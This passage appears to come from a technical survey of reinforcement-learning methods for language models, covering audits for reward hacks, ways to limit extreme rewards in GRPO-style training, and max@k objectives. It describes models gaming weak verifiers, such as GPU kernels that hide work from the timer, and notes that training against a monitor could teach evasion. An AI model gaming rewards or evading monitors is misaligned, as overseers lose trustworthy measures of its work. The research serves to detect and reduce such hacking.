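The experiments by Li and colleagues used models with three and four billion parameters and ran for only 40 steps, which is too few to show whether hacking returns later. All the runs began with hacks in about a quarter of the rollouts, and low-pass audits may work less well once hacking is widespread. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks got a reward of 0.5, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80 per cent. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more hacks than random groups.

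The strong verifier was reliable and used few resources in both environments. If it missed one kind of hack, audits would penalise the others but leave that one with its full reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda likewise warn that training against a monitor could lead a model to evade it.

### Reading the log of an audited run

Reflected penalties add a spike at the bottom of the reward distribution. In LeetCode, a caught hack gets −2.5, while a malformed answer gets 0. But the hack was well-formed and passed the weak verifier, so a growing spike at −2.5 doesn't mean that the model is losing the ability to write working code.

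The mean reward can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose that 40 per cent of rollouts are correct, 25 per cent are hacks and 35 per cent fail. Without audits, the mean is 2.45. If audits catch half of the hacks, it falls to 1.70, although the model hasn't changed. If training then turns all the hacks into ordinary failures, the mean is still 1.70. Correct answers stay at 40 per cent throughout.

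A log therefore needs separate fields for the weak verifier's original reward, whether the rollout was audited, and the strong verifier's verdict. The share of hacks among audited rollouts overstates hacking if audits target the rollouts most likely to be hacks. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55 to 63 per cent of low-pass audits found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent of audits in random group order. Auditing a small random sample of accepted rollouts, solely for measurement, gives a less biased estimate.

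## Limiting the influence of extreme rewards

Audits require a strict verifier and are meant to find hacks rather than timing errors. A team can also limit how much any single reward changes the update, regardless of why that reward is extreme. It can apply this limit to the measurement, the reward computed from it, or the advantage.

The earlier group of eight is enough to compare the methods. It has six failures at −1, a sound solution at 1.2 and one reward of 12. Here the two positive rewards are taken to be the speed-ups of correct GPU kernels. Ordinary standardisation gives the sound solution an advantage of only +0.07.

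### More reliable measurements

Removing a measurement error before computing the reward keeps it from affecting the other rollouts in the group. In CUDA-L1, Li, Wang and colleagues combined repeated timing, a median and a re-check. Half an hour of timing gave between tens of thousands and a million paired runs, depending on the kernel. They split these runs into seven buckets and took the median of the bucket averages, which stays within the range of the undisturbed averages if at least four buckets are undisturbed.

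The re-check on a second GPU applies to any speed-up above 3 or above twice the previous record. The second condition matters only while the record is below 1.5, because after that twice the record is at least 3. For example, when the record is 1.1, a speed-up of 2.3 is re-checked.

If one measurement in 1,000 is badly wrong and the errors are independent, a measurement and its re-check are both wrong about once in a million cases. But the re-check doesn't catch errors that repeat. A kernel that hides work from the timer does so on every GPU, so the second measurement shows the same false speed-up.

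Long timing runs also use a lot of GPU time. If 220 of 1,000 rollouts reach the timing stage and each is timed for half an hour, timing takes 110 GPU-hours per training step. A team with less hardware could time every kernel briefly and do long runs only for those with unusually high results. Twelve long runs would take six GPU-hours.

### Clipping, logarithms and discrete levels

The reward function can also compress large values. The table shows the standardised advantages in the example group under five reward rules.

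| Reward rule | Each failure | Sound solution | Last rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | −0.45 | +0.07 | +2.61 |
| Speed-up clipped at 3 | −0.55 | +1.01 | +2.28 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the speed-up | −0.48 | +0.35 | +2.55 |
| Discrete levels | −0.57 | +1.38 | +2.03 |
| CUDA-L1's smoothing | −0.48 | +0.33 | +2.55 |

Clipping replaces a reward r with min(r, c), where c is the cap. A cap of 3 restores most of the sound solution's advantage and reduces the last rollout's by only 13 per cent. However, clipping removes all differences above the cap. If the sound solution were 3 times as fast as the reference, both working kernels would get an advantage of +1.73, and the update would not favour the 12× kernel.

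A logarithm keeps those differences, because each doubling of speed adds the same amount. It also makes timing errors more symmetrical. The earlier example had a kernel timed once at half its true duration and once at one and a half times its true duration, which gave an average speed-up of 1.33. Averaging the logarithms instead gives the equivalent of 1.15.

In the example group, the logarithm helps less than the cap because it also lowers the sound solution's reward from 1.2 to 0.26, closer to the failures' rewards. With a penalty of −3, as in Mahmud and colleagues' rule, the sound solution would get +0.89. The logarithm also needs a lower limit, because without one a correct kernel running at less than half the reference's speed would score below −1, worse than a failure in this group.

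A third option is to use only a few reward levels. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a kernel −1 if it fails the correctness check and 1 if it passes. The reward rises to 2 if a correct kernel takes over 5 per cent less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin. In the table, the 12× kernel is assumed to beat both, and the 1.2× kernel to beat only ordinary PyTorch.

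Dai and colleagues argue that rewarding raw speed-up produces outliers and favours easy kernels, since some operations leave much more room for improvement than others. They report that the discrete reward did significantly better than raw speed-up. The finished model wrote correct kernels for 98.8 per cent of KernelBench tasks and beat the compiler on 96.8 per cent, though it also had 6,000 new training tasks and a more careful initialisation.

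Their system uses PPO with a learned critic, so the benefit may differ in size in group-based training, where comparing only rollouts for the same prompt already removes part of the difference between easy and hard tasks. Discrete levels can also end learning early, because a group in which every rollout has reached level 3 has zero variance, even if one kernel is four times as fast as another.

CUDA-L1's reward smoothing clips rewards after standardising them:

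r_smooth = clip((r − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5).

Li, Wang and colleagues chose 1.5 because they consider a 1.5× speed-up over PyTorch significant. But the formula clips at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, which in the example group is a speed-up of 7.3×. The values in the table use the group's μ and σ and are then standardised again, as in GRPO. Because the extreme reward inflates both μ and σ, the smoothing raises the sound solution only to +0.33.

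### Changing the advantage formula

Other methods leave the rewards as they are and compute the advantages differently. The table shows what they do to the example group.

| Advantage | Each failure | Sound solution | Last rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | −0.45 | +0.07 | +2.61 |
| Ranks, with ties averaged | −0.57 | +1.43 | +2.00 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 0 | +22,000 | +130,000 |
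| Bounded residuals | −0.58 | +1.62 | +1.84 |
| Last rollout weighted 0.01 after standardising | −0.45 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Last rollout weighted 0.01 before standardising | −0.37 | +2.06 | +0.14 |

### Ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use only the order of the rewards. If ρ is a rollout's rank, with 1 for the highest reward, its advantage is

A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1)/(G − 1).

The best rollout gets +2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. The sound solution would get +1.43 whether the last reward was 1.5 or 100.

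GOPO is meant for reward models trained on pairs of answers, which learn to tell which answer is better but not reliably by how much. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarisation, chat and instruction following. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. GPT-5 compared answers from the 8-billion-parameter GOPO and GRPO models at the same training steps, and judged GOPO's better in 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons for summarisation and 46 to 59 per cent for chat.

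Larger updates may explain part of GOPO's speed. In groups of eight without ties, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with GOPO and 1 with GRPO. Choi and colleagues connect the larger gradients to a faster rise in KL divergence.

GOPO has no rule for ties, which are rare with a reward model but common with penalties. If the software breaks ties arbitrarily, the six identical failures in the example group get advantages from +0.86 to −2, two of which are positive. An all-fail group would also no longer be harmless, because its rollouts would get advantages from +2 to −2 at random. Averaging the tied ranks solves both problems, giving each of the six failures −0.57 and every rollout in an all-fail group 0.

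Averaging doesn't help with near-ties. If eight kernels are equally fast but timing noise gives each a slightly different measured speed-up, GOPO still assigns them the full range of advantages.

### Median centring and the zero denominator

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) stud, ies small groups, in which a single high reward can shift the mean enough to reverse the signs of other advantages. To measure how often this happens, Kim sampled 128 rollouts for each of 250 prompts, then compared each advantage's sign in small random subsets with its sign in the full set. Reversals were most common in subsets of two and four, and less common when the median replaced the mean. In a separate test, reversing 5 per cent of the signs during training lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

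MC-GRPO computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − b) / (MAD + ε),

where b is the median reward, MAD is the median of the distances |rⱼ − b|, and ε is a small constant. It samples G + 1 rollouts and leaves the median one, whose advantage is zero, out of the update. The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, in per cent. The middle column is a control that also samples an extra rollout but keeps the mean.

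| Group size | GRPO | GRPO with an extra rollout | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.92 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The control suggests that the extra rollout doesn't explain the gains in small groups, but Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the 83.54 per cent came from three or four rollouts per prompt. Across five combinations of model and dataset, MC-GRPO gained 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points with groups of four and 0.02 to 2.6 with groups of eight. Training with groups of four took 7 to 22 per cent longer.

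Dividing by the MAD can produce extreme advantages when most rollouts share a penalty. If more than half of the rewards are equal, the median is that shared value and the MAD is zero. Kim's only safeguard is ε, which is then the whole denominator. With ε = 0.0001, the sound solution in the example group gets an advantage of 2.2/0.0001 = 22,000, while the failures get zero. Adding a ninth rollout would not help, because at least six of the nine would still be failures.

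In an odd-sized group with only two reward levels, the MAD is always zero because one level must have a majority. Kim's accuracy rewards had two levels for the MATH problems and three for GSM8K, so zero denominators must have been common if the code followed the printed formula. Kim used the AdamW optimiser, which largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, and this may explain why training still worked.

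The Dr. GRPO experiments avoid the problem by not dividing by the MAD. With groups of four, median centring alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 83.24 to 86.35 per cent. In the example group, it would give the failures an advantage of 0, the sound solution +2.2 and the last rollout +13. The sound solution's advantage stays positive, but the update doesn't discourage the failures, and the extreme reward keeps its full size. Software that divides by the MAD should switch to the standard deviation when the MAD is zero, or set a minimum divisor in the units of the reward.

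Even when the median absolute deviation (MAD) isn't zero, dividing by it removes the limit that standardisation places on the advantage. In a group of five, the standardised advantage can't exceed 2. With the MAD, if the rewards are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 100, the median and the MAD are both 1, so the last rollout gets an advantage of about 99.

### Bounded residuals

Li, Tian and colleagues prove that a robust centre alone can't limit the influence of an extreme reward if the method divides every reward's distance from the centre by the same number. As the extreme reward grows, its advantage grows without limit if the divisor stays bounded, and the other advantages shrink towards zero if the divisor grows with that reward.

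Their method, RoVR-GSPO, therefore limits the distances before computing the divisor. It finds a robust centre θ and passes each residual u = r − θ through

χ(u) = u / √(1 + (u/κ)²).

The function χ hardly changes small residuals r − θ, while its output for large ones approaches κ. The advantage is χ(r − θ) divided by the root mean square of the group's bounded residuals. This divisor has a small minimum value to avoid division by zero.

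In the example group, with κ = 1 and the simplest centre, which treats the whole group as one block, θ is −0.67, whereas the mean is 0.9. The sound solution's residual falls from 1.87 to 0.88, and the last rollout's from 12.67 to 1.00. The resulting advantages are close to those that ordinary standardisation would give if the last reward were 1.5.

Li, Tian and colleagues also applied the formula in their test on saved rewards. The table shows the results for the largest shift, 16 standard deviations.

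| Advantage | Growth of the divisor | Contrast left among the other rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 27.4-fold | 3.6% |
| Robust centre only | 28.2-fold | 3.5% |
| Robust centre and bounded residuals | 1.9-fold | 52% |

The evidence from training is less clear. In mathematics, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average score than its parent method, GSPO, in all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and reward type. But GSPO uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token, and RoVR-GSPO also limits the influence of unusual tokens on that ratio. In the test that separated the two changes, the change to rewards alone added 1.0 percentage point, the change to the ratio alone added 2.2, and both together added 4.0.

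About two-thirds of the gain from the reward part came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, on which the model solved an average of one more problem per run. The experiment therefore gives little support for using bounded residuals on their own, although they have a large effect on the advantages.

The constant κ must suit the unit of the rewards. With κ = 1, residuals of 3 and 12 become 0.95 and 1.00, so a very good kernel and an exceptional one influence the update almost equally. A larger κ preserves more of the difference but also lets errors influence the update more.

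### Weights from a second score

A formula that sees only the rewards treats an earned 12 and a false 12 alike. STAR-GRPO uses a second score of the same rollout, the *anchor*, to tell them apart. If D is the training score minus the anchor, the rollout's weight is

w = exp(−λ · max(0, (D − m)/s − q)),

where m and s are the centre and scale of ordinary disagreements, q is a tolerance and λ controls how fast the weight falls. In the medical experiment, Tian and colleagues set m = 0, s = 0.1, q = 1.645 and λ = 2. A training score 0.1 above the anchor keeps its full weight. At 0.2 above, the weight is 0.49, and at 0.3 it is 0.07.

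The earlier analysis of this method showed that the weight must be applied before standardisation. If the last rollout in the example group gets a weight of 0.01 only after standardisation, the sound solution's advantage stays at +0.07, because the mean and standard deviation still include the full reward of 12. Using the weight to calculate the mean and standard deviation lowers them to −0.67 and 0.91, and raises the sound solution's advantage to +2.06.

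Ordinary weighted standardisation also multiplies each finished advantage by its rollout's weight. If all the other rewards in the group are 0, however, the suspicious rollout's advantage falls only in proportion to the square root of its weight, to 0.26 in a group of eight.

STAR-GRPO corrects this by bounding the residuals and scaling the weights so that no advantage can exceed its rollout's weight. If every rollout in a group is equally doubtful, the group's advantages shrink in proportion to the common weight. The method uses one scale for the whole batch, so the example group's exact advantages also depend on the other groups in the batch.

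In the medical experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions with scoring criteria. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training score, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied an anchor without seeing the criteria, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served only as an independent judge.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
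| Gap between the two | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |
| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The lower training score and higher independent score are consistent with STAR-GRPO reducing hacking. But GRPO had no access to the anchor, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weighting and how much from having a second judge. The typical weight was 0.7 to 0.9 for most of the run, so the method routinely reduced ordinary rewards as well as extreme ones.

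Their other experiment provides little evidence about weighting. The GRPO policy received its rewards through a faulty interface that passed token IDs to a reward model with a different vocabulary. STAR-GRPO, by contrast, optimised the score of the correctly decoded text, and its average weight never fell below 0.98. Its better result is therefore mainly evidence for repairing the interface.

Tian and colleagues prove that a second score also doesn't help against a hack that raises both scores by the same amount. The difference between the scores doesn't change, so the weight stays the same.

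### Real breakthroughs

All these methods can also weaken the reward for a real breakthrough. When most rollouts in a group are penalised, every success is unusual, and the best one may be the rollout most worth learning from. For example, a cap of 3 would give CUDA-L1's legitimate 64× kernel the same reward as any 3× kernel.

The loss is often modest when the group contains only one good solution. With bounded residuals, the 12× kernel still has the largest advantage in the example group. The loss is greater when the model already writes good kernels regularly and training has to teach it which are exceptional.

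A team with the resources to verify extreme rewards can separate breakthroughs from errors. It can cap every high reward provisionally, then restore the full value if a second timing run, a comparison with hardware limits and an inspection of the code all support it. Extreme rewards are rare, so this takes much less work than checking every rollout. A restored reward of 12 will still reduce the sound solution's advantage to +0.07, so the team may prefer to use the logarithm of the verified reward instead of its full value.

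CUDA-L1 also shows two earlier kernels and their speed-ups in each prompt, so the model can build on a very fast kernel even though smoothing limits that kernel's advantage and thus its direct effect on the update. This makes verification more important, because a hack that gets into the prompts can spread in the same way.

When a learned reward model gives an extreme score, it is often impractical to check whether the score is right. Limiting the score's influence is then safer, because the model's largest scores are not necessarily its most reliable.

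### Choosing a method by the source of the extremes

| Source of the extreme reward | Suitable method | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional timing errors | Repeated timing, a median and a re-check on another GPU | Errors that repeat on every GPU |
| Real speed-ups of very different sizes | Logarithm with a suitable penalty, or a cap that verification can lift | Less emphasis on the best kernels |
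| Reward model with an unreliable scale | Ranks with averaged ties, or bounded residuals | Answers in the wrong order |
| Noisy means in very small groups | Median centring without division by the MAD | No push away from failures that share the median reward |
| A hack that a second score does not reward | Weights applied before standardisation | Hacks that raise both scores |
| A known fault in the verifier | Repair of the verifier | Faults nobody has found yet |

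## Optimising for the best sample instead of the average

Limiting extreme rewards makes sense when every answer matters. Some users, however, sample many answers and keep only the best one. A team that needs a fast GPU kernel can generate 16, time them all and use the fastest. Someone looking for a formal proof needs only one that the proof checker accepts. In such a search, failures waste only compute, and the aim is to find a rare, very good answer.

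Optimising for the best sample works only if the user can recognise the best answer. A user who reads one reply per question gets the model's average quality.

### max@k and pass@k

The expected highest reward among k independent rollouts is

max@k = E[max(r₁, …, r_k)].

With pass/fail rewards, this is pass@k, the chance of at least one pass. If each rollout passes with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

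Ordinary training maximises the case k = 1. (Earlier formulas used k for the number of passes in a group. Here k is the number of attempts, and c is the number of passes.)

A group of G rollouts provides an estimate for any k up to G. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average over every possible set of k rollouts from the group. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimate of pass@k is

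1 − C(G − c, k) / C(G, k),

because C(G − c, k) of the sets contain only failures. For graded rewards, they sort the rollouts from lowest to highest. The reward in position i is the highest in C(i − 1, k − 1) of the sets, which gives its weight in the average.

The earlier group of eight had six failures at −1, a sound solution at 1.2 and one reward of 12. Of its 70 possible sets of four, 35 contain the 12, another 20 have 1.2 as their highest reward, and 15 contain only failures. The estimate of max@4 is therefore 6.13, while the group's mean reward is 0.9.

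### A better policy with a worse log

Suppose policy A always earns 1, while policy B earns −1 in 95 per cent of its rollouts and 10 in the other 5 per cent. For policy B, max@k is 10 − 11 × 0.95ᵏ.

| Attempts k | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 64 | 1 | 9.59 |

Policy A is better for up to three attempts, and policy B is better from four onwards. Training for the best of 16 would therefore favour policy B, even though its log would look alarming, with a median reward of −1 and no success in 44 per cent of its groups of 16. A log with mostly penalties and a few extreme rewards can thus be the intended result.

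Walder and Karkhanis show the same effect in a one-dimensional example. The policy draws a number x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training can move only its mean. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The best outcome is just below 1, but any number above 1 earns nothing. Solving for the mean that maximises max@k gives approximately these values:

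| Attempts k | Best mean | Samples above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 27% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 44% |

With one attempt, the policy has to keep a safe distance from the edge, but with 16, almost half of its samples can fail because one of the others will probably land close to 1.

### Hitchhiking samples

The simplest way to train for max@k is to draw k rollouts and give all of them the highest reward in the set. A failed rollout is then reinforced as strongly as the one that earned that reward, a problem that Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call *hitchhiking* in *RSPO*.

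The update is still correct on average. Every answer benefits equally from good answers elsewhere in its set, and because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, this shared benefit cancels over many samples. In any one batch, however, it adds a lot of noise, and larger sets contain more weak answers that get credit for another answer's success. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, accuracy fell as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8.

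For pass/fail rewards, they remove the problem by working out how much one answer's probability matters. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with respect to p is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

Each correct rollout gets this weight, and each failure gets zero. With k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a prompt that the model passes 1 per cent of the time, and 0.06 for one that it passes half the time. Ordinary training gives every correct rollout a weight of 1 before centring, so training for pass@8 puts more weight on prompts with a pass rate below about 26 per cent and less on the rest.

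For graded rewards, a rollout's credit is its *marginal contribution*, the average amount by which it raises the highest reward when it joins k − 1 others. The version that Walder and Karkhanis preferred in their experiments subtracts from each set's maximum the maximum it would have without the rollout, which gives the same formula.

The table shows the credit in the example group for k = 4, leaving out a factor common to all the rollouts. The first row gives the ordinary centred advantage for comparison.

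| Credit | Each failure | Sound solution | Last rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred reward | −1.90 | +0.30 | +11.10 |
| Average maximum of the sets containing the rollout | +5.20 | +5.83 | +12.00 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | +1.26 | +12.06 |
| Marginal contribution, centred (MaxPO) | −1.86 | −0.60 | +11.74 |

The second row contains the hitchhikers. The marginal contribution removes them, since a failure never raises a set's maximum.

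### Centring the credit

The last row comes from Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. They point out that the marginal contribution gives the right update on average but is never negative, so every sampled answer is either reinforced or left alone. This shared upward push adds noise.

Subtracting the average credit of the other rollouts, as leave-one-out does for ordinary rewards, would introduce a bias because the last rollout's baseline would depend on its own reward. The sound solution raises the maximum only in sets that don't contain the 12, so its credit depends on the 12. To avoid this bias, Takashiro and colleagues recompute each of the other credits as if the rollout in question had never been sampled. This *leave-two-out* baseline makes the credits in every group sum to zero while keeping the average update correct.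 It requires k to be at most G − 1.

A rollout's advantage is the average maximum of the sets that contain it, minus the average maximum of the sets that don't. The sound solution gets −0.60 because a set of four that contains it is less likely to also contain the 12.

Researchers disagree about whether credit without negative values is harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider it beneficial, because pushing probabilities down can make training unstable. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, found that training with Walder and Karkhanis's method quickly reduced the variety of the model's answers, which they attribute to the lack of negative advantages. Takashiro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for centring, because they compared training with and without it in the same set-up. Zhang and colleagues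 compared their method only with others that also lacked centring.

### Moving gradually from the mean to the maximum

Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)].

When β is close to 0, this *risk-sensitive* objective is close to the mean. As β grows, the exponential gives high rewards more weight, and the objective approaches the highest reward that the policy can produce. For policy B, it rises from −0.45 at β = 0 to 1.20 at β = 0.25 and 8.50 at β = 2, approaching its limit of 10. Policy A scores 1 at every β, so the objective favours policy B once β exceeds about 0.23.

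The advantage of a rollout is

Aᵢ = (1/β) × (exp(βrᵢ) / average of exp(βrⱼ) − 1),

where the average covers the whole group. These advantages also sum to zero.

Jiang and colleagues argue that their formula gives a training signal in cases where pass@k training gives none. With k = 8 and groups of 16, the marginal contribution is zero for every rollout once ten or more pass, because any seven other rollouts then include at least one pass. With β = 2, their formula still gives a single failure among 15 passes an advantage of −0.43.

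They also prove that an ordinary update can make the best answer less probable when another answer is better than average. A large enough β always makes the best answer more probable, but raising β beyond some point shrinks the gain per update. In a test with 100 possible actions, they started the policy near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Policies with β below 4 stayed at 0.6, and those with β of 4 or more found the best action.

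### Results with language models

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B with groups of 16 and several values of k. The reward was pass/fail for mathematics and the share of tests passed for programming. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems, averaged over three runs.

| k in training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@16 | Programming, pass@1 | Programming, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
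| 1 | 22.2 | 42.6 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 45.3 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 47.1 | 36.5 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 71.9 |

Training with k = 8 lowered performance in single attempts by less than two percentage points and raised performance over 16 attempts by about 6 and 11 points. Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps avoided the loss in single attempts while keeping some of the gain.

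The benefit was much larger on the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a visual reasoning benchmark, which were still hard for this model. With k = 1, training stalled after the model had solved 12 per cent of the training puzzles at least once, whereas with k = 8 it solved 84 per cent. Even the single-attempt score on new puzzles rose, from 2 to 27 per cent, so optimising for the best attempt can also improve the average when successes are otherwise too rare to learn from.

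Setting k equal to the group size works less well, because the group then contains only one set of k rollouts. An earlier method with this restriction solved 22 per cent of the training puzzles. Zhang and colleagues also got their worst results with k = 4 and groups of four, and they recommend groups of at least 2k rollouts.

Jiang and colleagues compared methods on six mathematics benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages in per cent were:

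| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | 16.7 | 36.6 |
| Risk-sensitive, β = 2 | 21.3 | 42.0 |

The poor result for Walder and Karkhanis's method contrasts with their own experiments, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and training set-up. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the risk-sensitive objective raised pass@1 from 26.6 to 28.6 per cent and pass@32 from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent. Two other pass@k methods did better at pass@32 (49.8 and 51.0 per cent) but not at pass@1. The risk-sensitive objective is therefore better described as a compromise between the two measures than as the strongest way to raise pass@k.

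Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 and measured pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks. Centring the credit improved the average by 5.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the Llama model, it also lowered a rough measure of gradient variance, taken from the optimiser's records, by 77 per cent at the end of training. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

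### The cost in data

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) proves that learning a nearly optimal policy for max@k can take about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning.

Optimising for the best of k samples makes small differences between low success rates important. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability about 1/k, and one is better by ε/k. The difference hardly matters in a single attempt, but over k attempts it changes the chance of at least one success by roughly ε. Telling apart two success rates near p that differ by Δ takes about p/Δ² samples, which here is (1/k) / (ε/k)² = k/ε².

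The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the learner can sample any action in any state. The bound applies to the hardest cases, and an algorithm matches it when the permitted error is small. A language model generalises between prompts, so the factor of k is a warning about rare successes rather than a prediction of training time.

Poiani and colleagues also let the policy use the results of earlier attempts, which can raise the expected maximum reward above what independent rollouts achieve. Suppose the policy has two attempts and can choose between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9, and a risky one, which gives 1 with probability 0.25. Planning one of each gives an expected maximum of 0.588. Taking the safe action first, then the risky one if it succeeds or the safe one again if it fails, gives 0.608. For many attempts, they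 construct a problem in which adapting raises the expected maximum by at least about 24 per cent.

### Greater exposure to reward errors

An objective that rewards the highest score also rewards errors that inflate it. If the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, a model that solves nothing has a measured pass@1 of 1 per cent but a measured pass@16 of 15 per cent. Similarly, if 1 per cent of policy A's rewards are misread as 10, its measured mean rises from 1 to 1.09, while its measured max@16 rises from 1 to 2.34.

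Errors also affect the other rollouts more strongly. In the example group, centred rewards discourage the sound solution once the last reward exceeds 14.4. With the centred credit for max@k, the threshold is 16.6 − 2.2k, which is 12.2 for k = 2 and 7.8 for k = 4. With the risk-sensitive advantage and β = 2, it is 2.2. The risk-sensitive advantage limits the weight of the extreme rollout to (G − 1)/β, or 3.5 in a group of eight, but Jiang and colleagues chose β = 2 for pass/fail rewards, and a team that uses speed-ups as rewards would need a much smaller value.

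With pass/fail rewards, pass@k training concentrates on groups with few passes. For k = 8 and groups of 16, a pass has a marginal contribution of 1 if it is the only one in its group, but 0.001 if it is one of eight. A hack that produces the only accepted answer to a hard prompt would therefore get the full weight. Once the hack was common, the weight on each passing answer would fall almost to zero, which would slow the hack's further spread but also leave little incentive to find an honest solution.

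These consequences are inferred from the formulas, not measured in trained models. The language-model experiments above used mathematics answers, program tests and puzzles, and did not vary the error rate of the rewards. Takashiro and colleagues list noisy rewards among the conditions that still need testing, and Jiang and colleagues note that pass@k approximates the value of choosing the best of k answers only if the reward model is reliable. The earlier calculation of how timing noise inflates the highest measured speed-up applies to selection, not training.

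Verifying the highest rewards before computing the advantages is therefore even more important when training for max@k. For large k, only a few rollouts in each group make a substantial marginal contribution, so checking those few addresses most of the risk from incorrect rewards. Capping the rewards instead would erase differences among the highest-scoring samples, which the search needs to find the best one.
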